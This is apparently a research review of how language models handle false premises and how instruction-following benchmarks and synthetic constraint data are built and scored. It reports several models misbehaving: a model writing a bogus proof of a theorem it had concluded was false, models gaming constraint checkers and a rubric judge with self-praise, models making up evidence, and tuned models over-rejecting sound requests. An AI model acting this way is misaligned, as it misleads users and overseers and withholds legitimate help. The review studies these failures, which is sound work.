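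Ouyang and colleagues blamed the problem on the shortage of false premises in the training requests, and expected that deliberately collecting more requests with false premises would greatly reduce it. This fits the odds formula, since a model learns little about handling a faulty question from a demonstration that answers a sound one.

However, the sock answer came from a version of the model that had also been through preference training. OpenAI had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which Ouyang and colleagues think taught the model to hedge too much, and the sock answer hedges throughout. The original GPT-3 also accepted the premise, replying that people who eat socks taste "the essence of enlightenment". Ouyang and colleagues picked this question to illustrate the fault, so it can't show how common the fault was, but it suggests that tuning failed to remove GPT-3's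 existing tendency to accept false premises.

### Three ways a request can be faulty

Any direct answer to the sock question has to accept its false premise. Other requests, such as one to prove a false theorem, can't be carried out at all. Still others can be followed literally, but only by defeating the requester's aim. An example is a request for a letter that warns patients about a drug's side effects and tells them to take the same drug under another name.

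These types overlap, because whoever asks for the letter probably believes that the two names belong to different drugs. But the letter is a better test for literal compliance, because it satisfies the wording of the request and fails only to serve its purpose. A bogus proof of a false theorem isn't a proof, so it doesn't satisfy even the wording.

Models sometimes produce bogus proofs. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quotes an example Anthropic published about Claude Opus 4. While working on a difficult theorem, the model concluded in its scratchpad that the theorem couldn't be true, but it then wrote a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem. Anthropic reported this in a review of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, so imitation of example answers isn't obviously the cause.

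A question can also be unanswerable because the documents supplied with it are flawed. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested models with such documents and found that even frontier models struggled to recognise when they should decline.

### How often real questions contain false premises

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) studied questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment and judged whether the comment exposed a false premise, and a third settled disagreements. Of 8,466 questions, 2,202 (26%) contained a false premise.

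Most of these premises were much subtler than the one about socks. One person asked how any action can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The question wrongly assumes that both forces act on the same object, in which case they would cancel out. Another asked how power plants store current, but power plants don't store current.

The 26% figure depends on what counts as false. Another team found false premises in only 10% of questions from the same forum, because it left out premises that were only partly wrong. People also post on this forum when something puzzles them, often because they have misunderstood it, so the rate among all requests to an assistant is probably lower. Yu and colleagues put the rate below 5% in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, although its creators had filtered it heavily.

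The models of 2022 were poor at spotting these premises. Random guessing scored about 48 out of 100, and the best model that didn't see the comment scored 67.1. People who could search the web but couldn't see the comment scored only 70.9, and those who could see it scored 85.1. Many of the human errors came from real disagreement about what the question meant or whether its mistake was worth correcting.

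A writer who doesn't notice the mistake about Newton's law will answer the question as asked, and the model will learn from a demonstration that accepts the false premise. Telling writers to refute false premises, as OpenAI told its labelers in its evaluation instructions, helps only when they recognise the premise as false.

### Learning to object from a few hundred examples

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, avoided this difficulty by using premises that almost anyone can see are false. Their dataset, FalseQA, contains 2,365 questions such as "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" Twenty annotators wrote the questions and explained what was wrong with each. They also wrote a sound version of each question, changing as little as possible, so that a model couldn't pick out the faulty questions by their style.

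Hu and colleagues trained several models on these pairs. The largest was MACAW-11B, which its developers had already tuned to answer questions. Training on FalseQA alone made it object to ordinary questions too, so the researchers also tried mixing in some ordinary questions with normal answers:

| Training | False premises caught | Ordinary questions wrongly rejected | Answer score on ordinary questions |
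|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| 256 pairs plus ordinary questions | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.4 |
| All 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| All pairs plus ordinary questions | 85.6% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

After training on 256 pairs, the model went from catching about one false premise in eleven to catching four in five. So few examples can't have taught it the facts behind the 687 faulty questions in the test set, so it must already have learned many of them. When the training data included no ordinary questions, the model also rejected almost a quarter of the ordinary questions in the test. Adding ordinary questions to the training data nearly eliminated these errors, though the model still answered ordinary questions worse than before the training.

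The share of false premises a model catches can be misleading by itself. Without examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 labelled 98.5% of the faulty questions as tricky, but its overall accuracy was only 53.2%. Half the test questions were sound, so it must have labelled about 92% of those as tricky too.

### The cost of objecting too often

How much these errors matter depends on how common false premises are. Suppose 250 of 1,000 questions have one, roughly the rate on the Reddit forum. A model with the error rates of MACAW-11B after 256 pairs would catch 203 of them and wrongly reject 179 of the 750 sound questions, so 47% of its objections would be mistaken. If only 50 questions had a false premise, 85% of its objections would be mistaken. For the version that was also trained on ordinary questions, the figure at the Reddit rate would be only about 7%.

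Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same conflict in newer systems. A common method has a model list a question's assumptions and check each one before answering. Methods that did better on questions with false assumptions tended to do worse on questions with true ones, because their weak fact-checking rejected true assumptions too. Many benchmarks hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of false premises than real use does.

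*The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found the same drawback with a wider range of requests. Its dataset, CoCoNot, covers requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil, including incomplete, unsupported and unsafe ones. GPT-4 wrongly complied with as many as 30% of them in some categories. Supervised tuning on synthetic examples made models comply less often, but ordinary tuning of a finished assistant also made it refuse good requests and weakened its general abilities. Training only a small set of added weights gave a better balance.

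### Two names for the same drug

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested requests that defeat their own aim. They asked models to write a persuasive letter saying that a drug had new side effects and that people should take another drug instead. But the two names in the request were always the generic and brand names of the same drug, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol, so anyone who followed the advice would keep taking the drug the letter warned about.

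The team chose 50 drugs, some with names that are very common in pretraining text and some with rarer names. In earlier work, it had found that all the models it tested could match generic and brand names almost perfectly. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded whether each reply complied and whether it explained the flaw. Its grades matched those of human reviewers on 98% of a sample of 50 replies.

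GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter in all 50 cases, and Llama 3 8B did so in 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most requests, but only 21 of the 50. Swapping the generic and brand names in the request gave similar results.

Chen and colleagues then added hints to the request. One hint told the models they could reject the request if they saw a logical flaw. With it, GPT-4o rejected 31 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32, while the Llama models hardly changed. Another hint told the models to recall how the two names were related before answering. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests and explained that the names meant the same drug. Llama 3 70B rejected 46 and GPT-4o-mini 31. Llama 3 8B rejected 33 without giving the right reason, so it may have learned from the hints only that it should reject the requests.

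The researchers also tried supervised tuning on 300 demonstrations. They gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the requests with both hints, collected the rejections, and paired these with the same requests without the hints. They then trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on the pairs, which taught them to reject such requests without the hints. For Llama 3 8B, training took less than an hour and would have cost under $10 in rented computing.

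The tuned models also rejected requests about things that were not in their training data. On 100 requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100, and it gave the right reason in 79. Llama 3 8B's rejections rose from 30 to 99, and it gave the right reason in 70. Both models became more likely to reject requests that treated two names for the same singer, writer or place as names for different ones.

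To check whether the tuned models rejected too many requests, Chen and colleagues wrote 20 sound requests based on real drug recalls, cancelled events and government announcements. The tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and the tuned Llama 3 8B with 12. The researchers conclude that tuning did not cause over-rejection, because the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic and their scores on ten general benchmarks hardly changed.

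This seems too generous. The models rejected a quarter and two fifths of the sound requests, more than they had before tuning, and an explanation is of little use to someone who needs a recall notice. Twenty requests are too few to measure these rates well, but the result is expected given the loss. Every demonstration was a rejection, so a model that rejected all requests of this kind would fit the data perfectly. Hu and colleagues' results suggest adding demonstrations that fulfil sound requests.

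### Not knowing, or knowing and answering anyway

A model might accept a false premise because it doesn't know the premise is false, or it might know and have learned to answer anyway. In the drug study, the models could match the names, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the letters they wrote. Telling GPT-4o that it could reject a request raised its rejections from 0 to 31, even though this permission contained no information about drugs.

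A model can have a fact and not use it. An office worker who knows both names of a drug might type up the letter without noticing the problem until someone asks whether it makes sense. The permission to reject also encouraged the models to look for a logical flaw, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o had noticed the flaw and complied anyway, or had not compared the names until it saw the hint. Claude Opus 4 had noticed the problem with its theorem, because it said so in its scratchpad.

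*Won't Get Fooled Again* has similar evidence about what models know. Hu and colleagues asked five models about tigers' eggs, and all five answered as if tigers lay eggs. When asked directly, "Do tigers lay eggs?", four answered correctly, but MACAW answered "Yes," even though the researchers write that every model passed such direct checks. The correct answer to both checks printed in the main text is no, so a model that tended to say no would also have passed.

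*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) describes a stricter check. The researchers asked models direct questions about political facts several times, wording some so that the right answer was yes and others so that it was no. A model that always said yes would get only half right. The researchers then compared these results with the models' answers to loaded questions that assumed something false.

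*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports a larger test, in which two models saw 6,914 pairs of statements, each a false premise and its correction, and chose the true one more than 98% of the time. For conversations in which a model had accepted the premise in its first reply, it still chose correctly over 95% of the time. Choosing between two printed statements is easier than noticing a mistake unprompted, but the result makes it hard to argue that the models simply lacked the facts.

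*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the model Minerva-7B on 25 facts, using five ways of asserting a matching falsehood for each. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly, and in 25 of those cases the researchers could read the true answer in its internal activity. It was wrong about 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, but only 3 with another wording, labelled "false premise". A lack of knowledge can't explain that difference, although the model may not use a fact when it answers, even if researchers can read that fact in its internal activity.

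The evidence suggests that models know enough to reject simple false premises but answer anyway. Lack of knowledge probably explains many of the errors on premises like those in the Reddit questions, which people often missed too.

The willingness to answer questions with false premises doesn't seem to have begun with supervised tuning. Bloom and OPT, two of the models that Hu and colleagues asked about tigers' eggs, had only been pretrained. Hu and colleagues think that obviously false premises are rare in ordinary text, so models have little chance to learn from it how people reject them. Models keep answering such questions after tuning on demonstrations that contain no false premises, but a few hundred demonstrations that do contain them can largely reverse the habit.

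### Recent models

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether reasoning before answering helps. It turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning on, the six models tested in December 2025 were 2 to 11 points more accurate overall, but they still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged, and 37% to 70% at the most insistent level.

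Some of the improvement may come from models disagreeing more in general. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B handled 67.2% of false claims correctly, up from 54.7%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both true and false claims.

The researchers also read 240 answers in which two models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning, and in 43% it had presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it. About 12% contained made-up evidence, nearly always when the user had demanded a report or article. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that a model may assume the user wants agreement. If so, the model is misjudging the user's purpose rather than reading the request too literally.

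Models from different developers vary widely in how often they challenge nonsense questions. BullshitBench consists of 100 such questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and three judge models grade whether each answer pushes back. Arena tested more than 80 models on it, found Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models far ahead of the rest, and suggested that specific training choices could be the reason. According to petergpt's project page, *BullshitBench v2*, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on 34 of the questions and partly challenged another 39 in May 2026. However, every question is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

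*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. One of the properties tested was resistance to false premises.

Size isn't the only factor in how well small models handle false premises. In a test described in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on people's own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The rate was 26.4% for a comparable Gemma model and 12.7% for a Llama model. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of sound questions.

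More specialised false premises still cause trouble for the strongest models. One question in Foster and colleagues' benchmark quotes a speech from *Othello* and asks how it shows Othello's jealous suspicions of Desdemona. He speaks these lines before he has any suspicions, and they express only love. The models tested included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and even the best still struggled with misleading assumptions.

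A model doesn't always fail the person when it leaves a false premise uncorrected. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) covers questions that contain a small error about a picture, such as calling a dog a cat. Models often ignored mistakes about where something was and answered the main question, perhaps because the location didn't matter to that question. In other cases, they corrected the error and then answered. Someone who asks what the cat is holding probably wants to know what the animal is holding, and a model can tell them that and also point out that the animal is a dog.

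A more capable model isn't necessarily less willing to go along with a falsehood. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It is more likely than they are to follow a system prompt that tells it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges that the falsehood would do little harm.

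## IFEval and what scoring constraints measures

A person or another model has to judge whether an answer handles a false premise well, but a short program can check whether an answer stays under a word limit. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test made up entirely of requirements that a program can check. It became the most popular test of how precisely models follow instructions, and many developers report their scores on it.

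### How IFEval scores an answer

IFEval has 25 types of verifiable constraint. Some limit the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or ban particular words, forbid commas, allow only capital letters, or require a fixed closing phrase. To write the prompts, the team attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to simple requests such as "write an essay". They used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations and to rephrase the rest, then checked every prompt by hand, which left 541 prompts.

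A program checks whether the answer meets each constraint. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions with the asterisks (which mark bold and italic text), the first line, or the last line removed, and with every combination of these cuts. The constraint counts as met if any of the eight versions passes. This avoids penalizing a model for opening with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that breaks a word limit, if removing the first line brings it within the limit.

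Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of all constraints met, so it gives partial credit. Each has a strict and a loose version, so every model gets four scores. In 2023, GPT-4's scores ranged from 76.9% (prompt-level, strict) to 85.4% (constraint-level, loose) for the same set of answers. Some later papers, such as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), average the four, so IFEval scores from different papers often can't be compared directly.

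### A useless answer that passes

Suppose a tenant asks for an email to a landlord, Mr Hale, who found no damage at the final inspection but is three weeks late in returning the deposit. The prompt also requires the answer to include the words "deposit" and "inspection", have at most 50 words, and contain no commas.

One possible answer is "The deposit is a deposit and the inspection is an inspection." It is useless to the tenant, but it passes all three checks under both strict and loose scoring because it contains both required words, is 11 words long and has no commas.

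A better answer starts with "Dear Mr Hale," on its own line, continues with "You found no damage at the inspection but my deposit is now three weeks late. Please return it this week or tell me what is holding it up." and ends with "Thank you" on a separate line. The tenant could send this immediately, but the comma after the landlord's name breaks a constraint. Under strict scoring, the email meets two of the three constraints and fails the prompt. It passes under loose scoring only because the comma is in the first line. With a comma in the middle, the email would fail under both.

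Whether the comma matters depends on why the tenant ruled commas out. If the email has to go into a comma-separated file, a comma could corrupt the file, so obeying the constraint serves the tenant's purpose. In IFEval there is usually no such reason, because the constraints were drawn at random. One of the paper's sample prompts is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the limit, so an answer with the wrong name would pass.

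Zhou and colleagues chose constraints that a program can check because the alternatives had serious problems. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and another team can't reproduce it exactly. A judge model may be biased, or less capable than the model it is judging. With an instruction such as "write with a funny tone", it isn't clear what counts as following it. A program gives the same result every time, and anyone can run it.

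IFEval therefore measures whether a model can satisfy the wording of one rather mechanical kind of instruction. Its scores don't show whether a model follows wording at the expense of people's purposes. A good answer to the tenant would meet all three constraints and also get the money back, and a model may score low simply because it can't do what a constraint requires. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) tested 256 models on 20 new checkable prompts, partly because newer models may have trained on existing benchmarks. The models passed 43.7% of the time overall but only 12.0% on tasks that involved manipulating letters and strings. A model that can't reliably reverse the letters of a word will fail such a task however literally it reads the instruction.

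### Scores near the ceiling

The best models score close to the maximum on IFEval. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models with strict, prompt-level scoring. GPT-5 came first with 95.9%, almost 20 points above GPT-4's score in 2023. The best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 92.1%.

To find out how well these scores hold up when the prompt changes slightly, the team built IFEval++. It keeps each of the 541 prompts and adds nine relatives. Three reword the prompt, three add a further harmless constraint, and three change the constraint or task a little, for example by asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. For a group of k related prompts, the measure is

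reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k prompts, and 0 otherwise

averaged over all the groups. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3%. The small model Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%.

Part of any such drop comes from requiring GPT-5 to pass all ten prompts. If each prompt were an independent attempt with a 95.9% chance of success, GPT-5 would pass all ten only 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66% of the time. If small changes to the prompt never affected the result, reliable@10 would stay at 95.9%. The real figure is between the two, so small changes do affect GPT-5, but its failures are concentrated in certain groups of prompts. Rewording lowered reliability the least. GPT-5 passed all four prompts in 90.4% of the groups made up of an original and three reworded versions.

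Dong and colleagues also did supervised tuning on two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using different demonstrations. The first copy's reliability fell slightly after tuning on Alpaca's general demonstrations. The second was tuned on altered IFEval prompts, with answers selected from Llama 3.3 70B's attempts, and its reliability climbed steadily to above 45%. Supervised tuning can therefore teach a model to obey constraints more dependably, but the demonstrations have to resemble the test closely. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports that choosing a smaller set of better demonstrations improved scores on knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset did better on IFEval.

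### Constraints that models have not practised

Developers often generate training data with IFEval's own constraints, so a high score may reflect practice on those 25 types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested for this with IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. They took the requests from unreleased WildChat conversations. The constraints include using an exact count of numbers, putting a French word at regular intervals, and writing two statements for every question.

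GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. The open model Tülu 3 8B shows how far the two tests can diverge at each stage of training:

| Tülu 3 8B after | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 72.8% | 20.7% |
| Preference training | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 82.4% | 28.9% |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's constraints. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores can't show this alone, because they also chose IFBench's constraints to be hard, and a model trained on neither set might also score lower on IFBench. Their conclusion has more support from a separate experiment, in which they used reinforcement learning to train a model on IFEval's types of constraint but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. That model did consistently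 worse on IFEval than one trained on the test's range, so it had partly learned to handle particular values.

### When the constraint displaces the answer

Capable models sometimes give answers like the useless sentence about the deposit. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes an IFBench prompt that required exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and received full credit. Without the constraint, it had answered the same question with a proper explanation. Three judge models rated the quality of the explanation 9.33 out of 10 on average and the five-number answer 2.00.

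The same trade-off appeared across the frontier models the researchers tested. Models with the highest constraint scores tended to write the worst answers, although all of them answered well without the constraints. Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because the judges compared each answer with the request alone. A one-sentence summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet will read badly even at its best. But a full explanation can easily include five numbers, so DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't have to drop the explanation.

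Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards seems to cause much of this. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a model trained this way was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices. The prompt also asked for certain words, and the model repeatedly wrote "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold without solving the problem.

Yoon and colleagues measured the effect by training five configurations of small models, which had already been through supervised tuning, with a reward for meeting constraints. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. They explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

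p(y | x, c) is proportional to p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

Here p(c | y, x) is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, and p(y | x) is the probability of that answer to the request without the constraints. The checking program scores only p(c | y, x). For the sentence about the deposit, p(c | y, x) is 1, but p(y | x) is close to zero because hardly anyone would answer the tenant that way.

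Rewarding p(y | x) as well did not solve the problem by itself, because one of the models learned to write long, repetitive text to which it assigned high probability. The researchers then gave a bonus only when an answer's probability fell within a normal range, which they set using the model's own answers with and without the constraints. This kept average quality at 4.6, but constraint satisfaction reached only 34.6%.

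Supervised tuning doesn't have this gap, since its loss covers the whole answer. A demonstration that meets the tenant's constraints and asks for the money teaches the model to do both. The gap can come back if developers use only a constraint checker to decide which demonstrations to keep.

### Instructions that go against habit

Models can also fail to do what the words say because they have learned a different habit. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, argue that demonstration writers follow an idealised pattern, with tidy formatting, correct facts and well-commented code, and that models have trouble departing from it when someone asks them to. They listed these conventions, reversed them, and wrote 1,012 prompts of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Judge models, which agreed with experts about 98% of the time, scored the answers. The percentages below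 are for the English prompts:

| Type of instruction | Example | OpenAI's o3, high effort | Qwen3-235B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice sum with no correct option | 57 | 35 |
| Intentional textual flaws | One typo in the first sentence, two in the second, three in the third | 88 | 36 |
| Code without comments | A database command with no comments | 83 | 85 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Ten pieces of fitness advice without lists or paragraphs | 68 | 22 |
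| Deliberately incorrect answers | Ten easy questions, only five to be answered correctly | 79 | 22 |
| Instructional induction | A problem that looks like a textbook exercise but asks for something simpler | 71 | 47 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Several questions, all cancelled except the last | 85 | 59 |
| Counterfactual answering | A question to answer from a passage with a false fact in it | 82 | 52 |

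Several models ranked lower here than on IFEval. Qwen3-235B-Instruct dropped from 5th to 13th in the paper's chart (the text says 15th), and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 4th to 9th. Kimi K2 fell four places, Claude Opus 4 without thinking fell three, and o4-mini fell two. Models that reasoned before answering generally did better, which fits Kou and colleagues' finding that thinking often makes models read "some" more literally.

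These results suggest that a tuned model sometimes isn't literal enough. If someone asks for advice without lists and the model writes a list anyway, it follows neither the wording of the request nor, presumably, its purpose. In one of the induction problems, two friends run at different speeds to the end of a 400-metre path, and the prompt asks how far each of them ran. A model that starts calculating with the speeds is solving the usual kind of speed problem instead of the one in the prompt, much as T0++ judged logic when the prompt asked about grammar.

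However, Zhang and colleagues tested only finished models, so supervised tuning may not have caused these habits. Preference training may also favour lists, and deliberate typos and wrong answers are presumably rare in pretraining text too. Some failures might come from a lack of ability, since making exactly three typos takes careful counting. But when the researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt and kept the best, four of the five models they tried scored close to 90% or above. This suggests habit, because the models could usually produce an answer that followed the instruction but often didn't on the first attempt.

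The overall score is also a poor measure of how literal a model is, because the question-correction prompts reward the opposite behaviour. They appear to ask the model to pick an option, but it has to object that none is right. Claude Opus 4 with thinking scored 90% on giving deliberately wrong answers but only 30% on question correction. On one question-correction prompt, about the weight of an empty cup, it correctly worked out 75 grams, saw that this wasn't an option, and chose 45 grams as a reasonable middle value. GPT-OSS-120B scored 33% and 66% on the same two tasks, yet the models' overall scores were nearly equal, at 67% for Claude and 65% for GPT-OSS-120B.

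Zhang and colleagues compare the instructions to IQ test puzzles and don't claim that the instructions are useful in themselves. Few people probably need exactly five wrong answers, though someone might well want advice without bullet points.

### Scoring more than the constraints

Rubric-based benchmarks use a judge model, so they can include requirements that no program could check. For the tenant's email, a rubric might keep the three constraints and add that the answer should address Mr Hale, ask for the money and mention that it is late. The sentence about the deposit would then meet three of the six criteria, and the real email would meet five. With partial credit, the useful answer scores higher. If an answer has to meet every criterion to score, both get zero.

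*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the all-or-nothing rule. The benchmark, from Meta, has 1,645 expert-written prompts, including long conversations and system prompts. Prompts have an average of roughly 6 to 10 criteria, depending on the category. GPT-5 met every criterion on 77.9% of prompts and Gemini 3 Pro on 74.7%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on IFEval but 51.4% on AdvancedIF.

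*AdvancedIF* still mostly measures whether a response follows the prompt's stated wording. The expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric, so no one had to guess at the prompt's intent as OpenAI's labelers did. But the criteria come from the prompt's explicit instructions, and the team avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions. One rubric, for a request for hikes in the Ozarks, covers the number of hikes, their order, the look of the headings and the format of the walking times, but not whether the hikes are good.

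Even so, rubrics detect much of the damage that constraint scores miss. Yoon and colleagues tested their models on *AdvancedIF* and two other rubric benchmarks. The models trained purely to meet constraints beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while those trained with the added bonus for likely answers did so in 40.

Some rubrics come closer to measuring whether a response serves the user's purpose. *LifeSearch* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents that research practical questions and write reports. Its 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task, distinguish explicit requests from implicit but reasonable requirements. One of its seven dimensions, task success, measures whether the report resolves the user's question or decision. Another recent set, ComplexConstraints, has 10 to 40 expert-written criteria for each of its 75 public prompts, according to *LIFT* (2026).

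Longer rubrics give the judge more chances to be wrong. The judge for *AdvancedIF*, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.723 (1 is perfect) for agreement with human experts on individual criteria. Even a judge that was right about each criterion 95% of the time would get ten independent criteria all right only about 60% of the time.

Models can also learn to mislead a judge. When He and colleagues used rubrics as a training reward, Llama 4 Maverick began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which could earn it undeserved credit. The team trained a better judge and added a criterion against such self-praise. Length and formatting can mislead judges without any such training. *RubricBench* (2026) tests whether judges can still choose the better answer in 1,147 pairs where these surface features favour the worse one.

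Partial credit can also give a wrong answer a substantial score. *scBench-Long* (2026) reports a test of AI agents on long analyses of single-cell biology data. Judges gave some rubric credit to 1,066 of 1,068 runs, but only 125 runs (11.7%) reached a correct final result. Failed runs still averaged 58.7% on the rubric, compared with 75.9% for successful runs.

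## Synthetic training data with added constraints

Developers also train models on requests with checkable constraints. Writing such requests by hand is slow, so they usually have a language model write the requests, the answers or both. Training on this data can greatly raise IFEval scores. It is harder to tell whether it also teaches a model to follow a constraint that defeats the point of a request. That depends partly on where the constraints come from.

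### From persona to demonstration

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. To improve how well the models followed precise instructions, the researchers built demonstrations around IFEval's own 25 types of constraint.

They first wrote 33 example instructions by hand, one or two for each type of constraint. They then took personas from Persona Hub, a public collection of short descriptions of imaginary people, such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". They gave GPT-4o a persona, an example instruction and a constraint, and asked it to write a new instruction that this person might give and that included the constraint. In a second prompt, they told GPT-4o to answer the instruction and satisfy every constraint in it.

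To take an invented example, given the researcher persona and a limit of exactly three paragraphs, GPT-4o might write "Explain to a new student why very deep networks are hard to train, in exactly three paragraphs" and then a three-paragraph explanation. The personas are there for variety, because a model writing thousands of instructions tends to repeat itself. The process produced 29,980 demonstrations, about 3% of the 939,344 in the full supervised tuning set.

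Lambert and colleagues filtered the demonstrations lightly. They removed answers that were empty or that mentioned AI models or their developers, and they checked the prompts for overlap with their test sets. They had programs that could check whether answers met the constraints, but they don't describe running them on these demonstrations.

The team checked whether some of its preference training data satisfied the added constraints. To build this data, the team attached IFEval's constraints to randomly chosen existing instructions, and GPT-4o rated answers from several models. Of more than 66,000 preferred answers, only about 26,000 satisfied their constraints. Adding just those 26,000 raised the IFEval score by one point, and the team used an unchecked set in the final mix.

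A constraint in the persona data may sometimes have a reason behind it that a model could learn. GPT-4o had both the persona and the constraint when it wrote the instruction, so it could choose a task that suited the limit, such as a conference abstract for a word count. But neither prompt required a reason for the limit, so the trained model is given one only if GPT-4o happened to write it into the instruction.

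### Making a prompt harder

*WizardLM* (2023) describes an older recipe, Evol-Instruct, in which a language model rewrites a simple prompt step by step into more complex ones, without starting from a list of constraints. The researchers tuned LLaMA on the prompts from all the steps. Tülu 3 includes 107,276 coding demonstrations made with a later version of the method, more than three times as many as its persona demonstrations with constraints.

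A starting prompt might ask for an email to a landlord about a late deposit. One rewrite might add that the landlord reads little English. This makes the task harder and gives the model a reason to use short words, so the answer can show how a circumstance should affect the writing. Another rewrite might ask for the email as a sonnet, which is also harder but serves no practical purpose. The method is designed to increase complexity, so the constraints it adds have a reason behind them only by chance.

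Human raters judged the evolved instructions better than human-written ones, and in GPT-4's evaluation the tuned model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's capacity on 17 of 29 skills. These comparisons cover the whole mixture of harder prompts, so they don't show what the added constraints contributed.

### Writing a checker for every constraint

Alibaba's Qwen team automated the checking as well, with a method called AutoIF, described in *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The team wrote a small set of instructions by hand, each with one constraint, and had a language model produce variations. The model also wrote several checking programs and test cases for each instruction. The team kept a program if it ran and got more than half of the test cases right, and kept a test case if more than half of the programs handled it correctly.

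A program can pass its tests and still check the wrong thing. To catch this, the model translated each program back into a plain instruction, and a second model looked for contradictions with the original. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes an adaptation of AutoIF for a Russian corporate model, in which this back-translation check removed 7,000 (14%) of the 50,000 constraints that had passed the earlier checks.

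AutoIF then attaches the surviving constraints to randomly chosen requests from real users. Because the constraints are unrelated to what the users wanted, some combinations are absurd. Dong and colleagues mention a request for a news article limited to two words. They had a model score each combination of request, constraint and answer from 1 to 10 for how well the parts fitted together, and dropped everything below 8.

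This filter matters for the choice between wording and purpose. Suppose a writer who satisfies the wording would obey the two-word limit 90% of the time, while one who serves the purpose would obey it 30% of the time and otherwise ask about it. Each demonstration that obeys the limit then divides the odds in favour of the purpose rule by 3, so ten divide them by about 59,000. Demonstrations that obey a three-paragraph limit leave the odds unchanged, because both writers would obey it.

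AutoIF removes examples in which the constraint clashes with the request. These are the demonstrations most likely to teach literal compliance, but they could also have shown a model how a sensible writer handles a clash. OpenAI lost a similar opportunity when it told labelers to skip very unclear requests. The remaining AutoIF examples teach the model to follow constraints that easily fit the request.

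### Reading constraints off an answer

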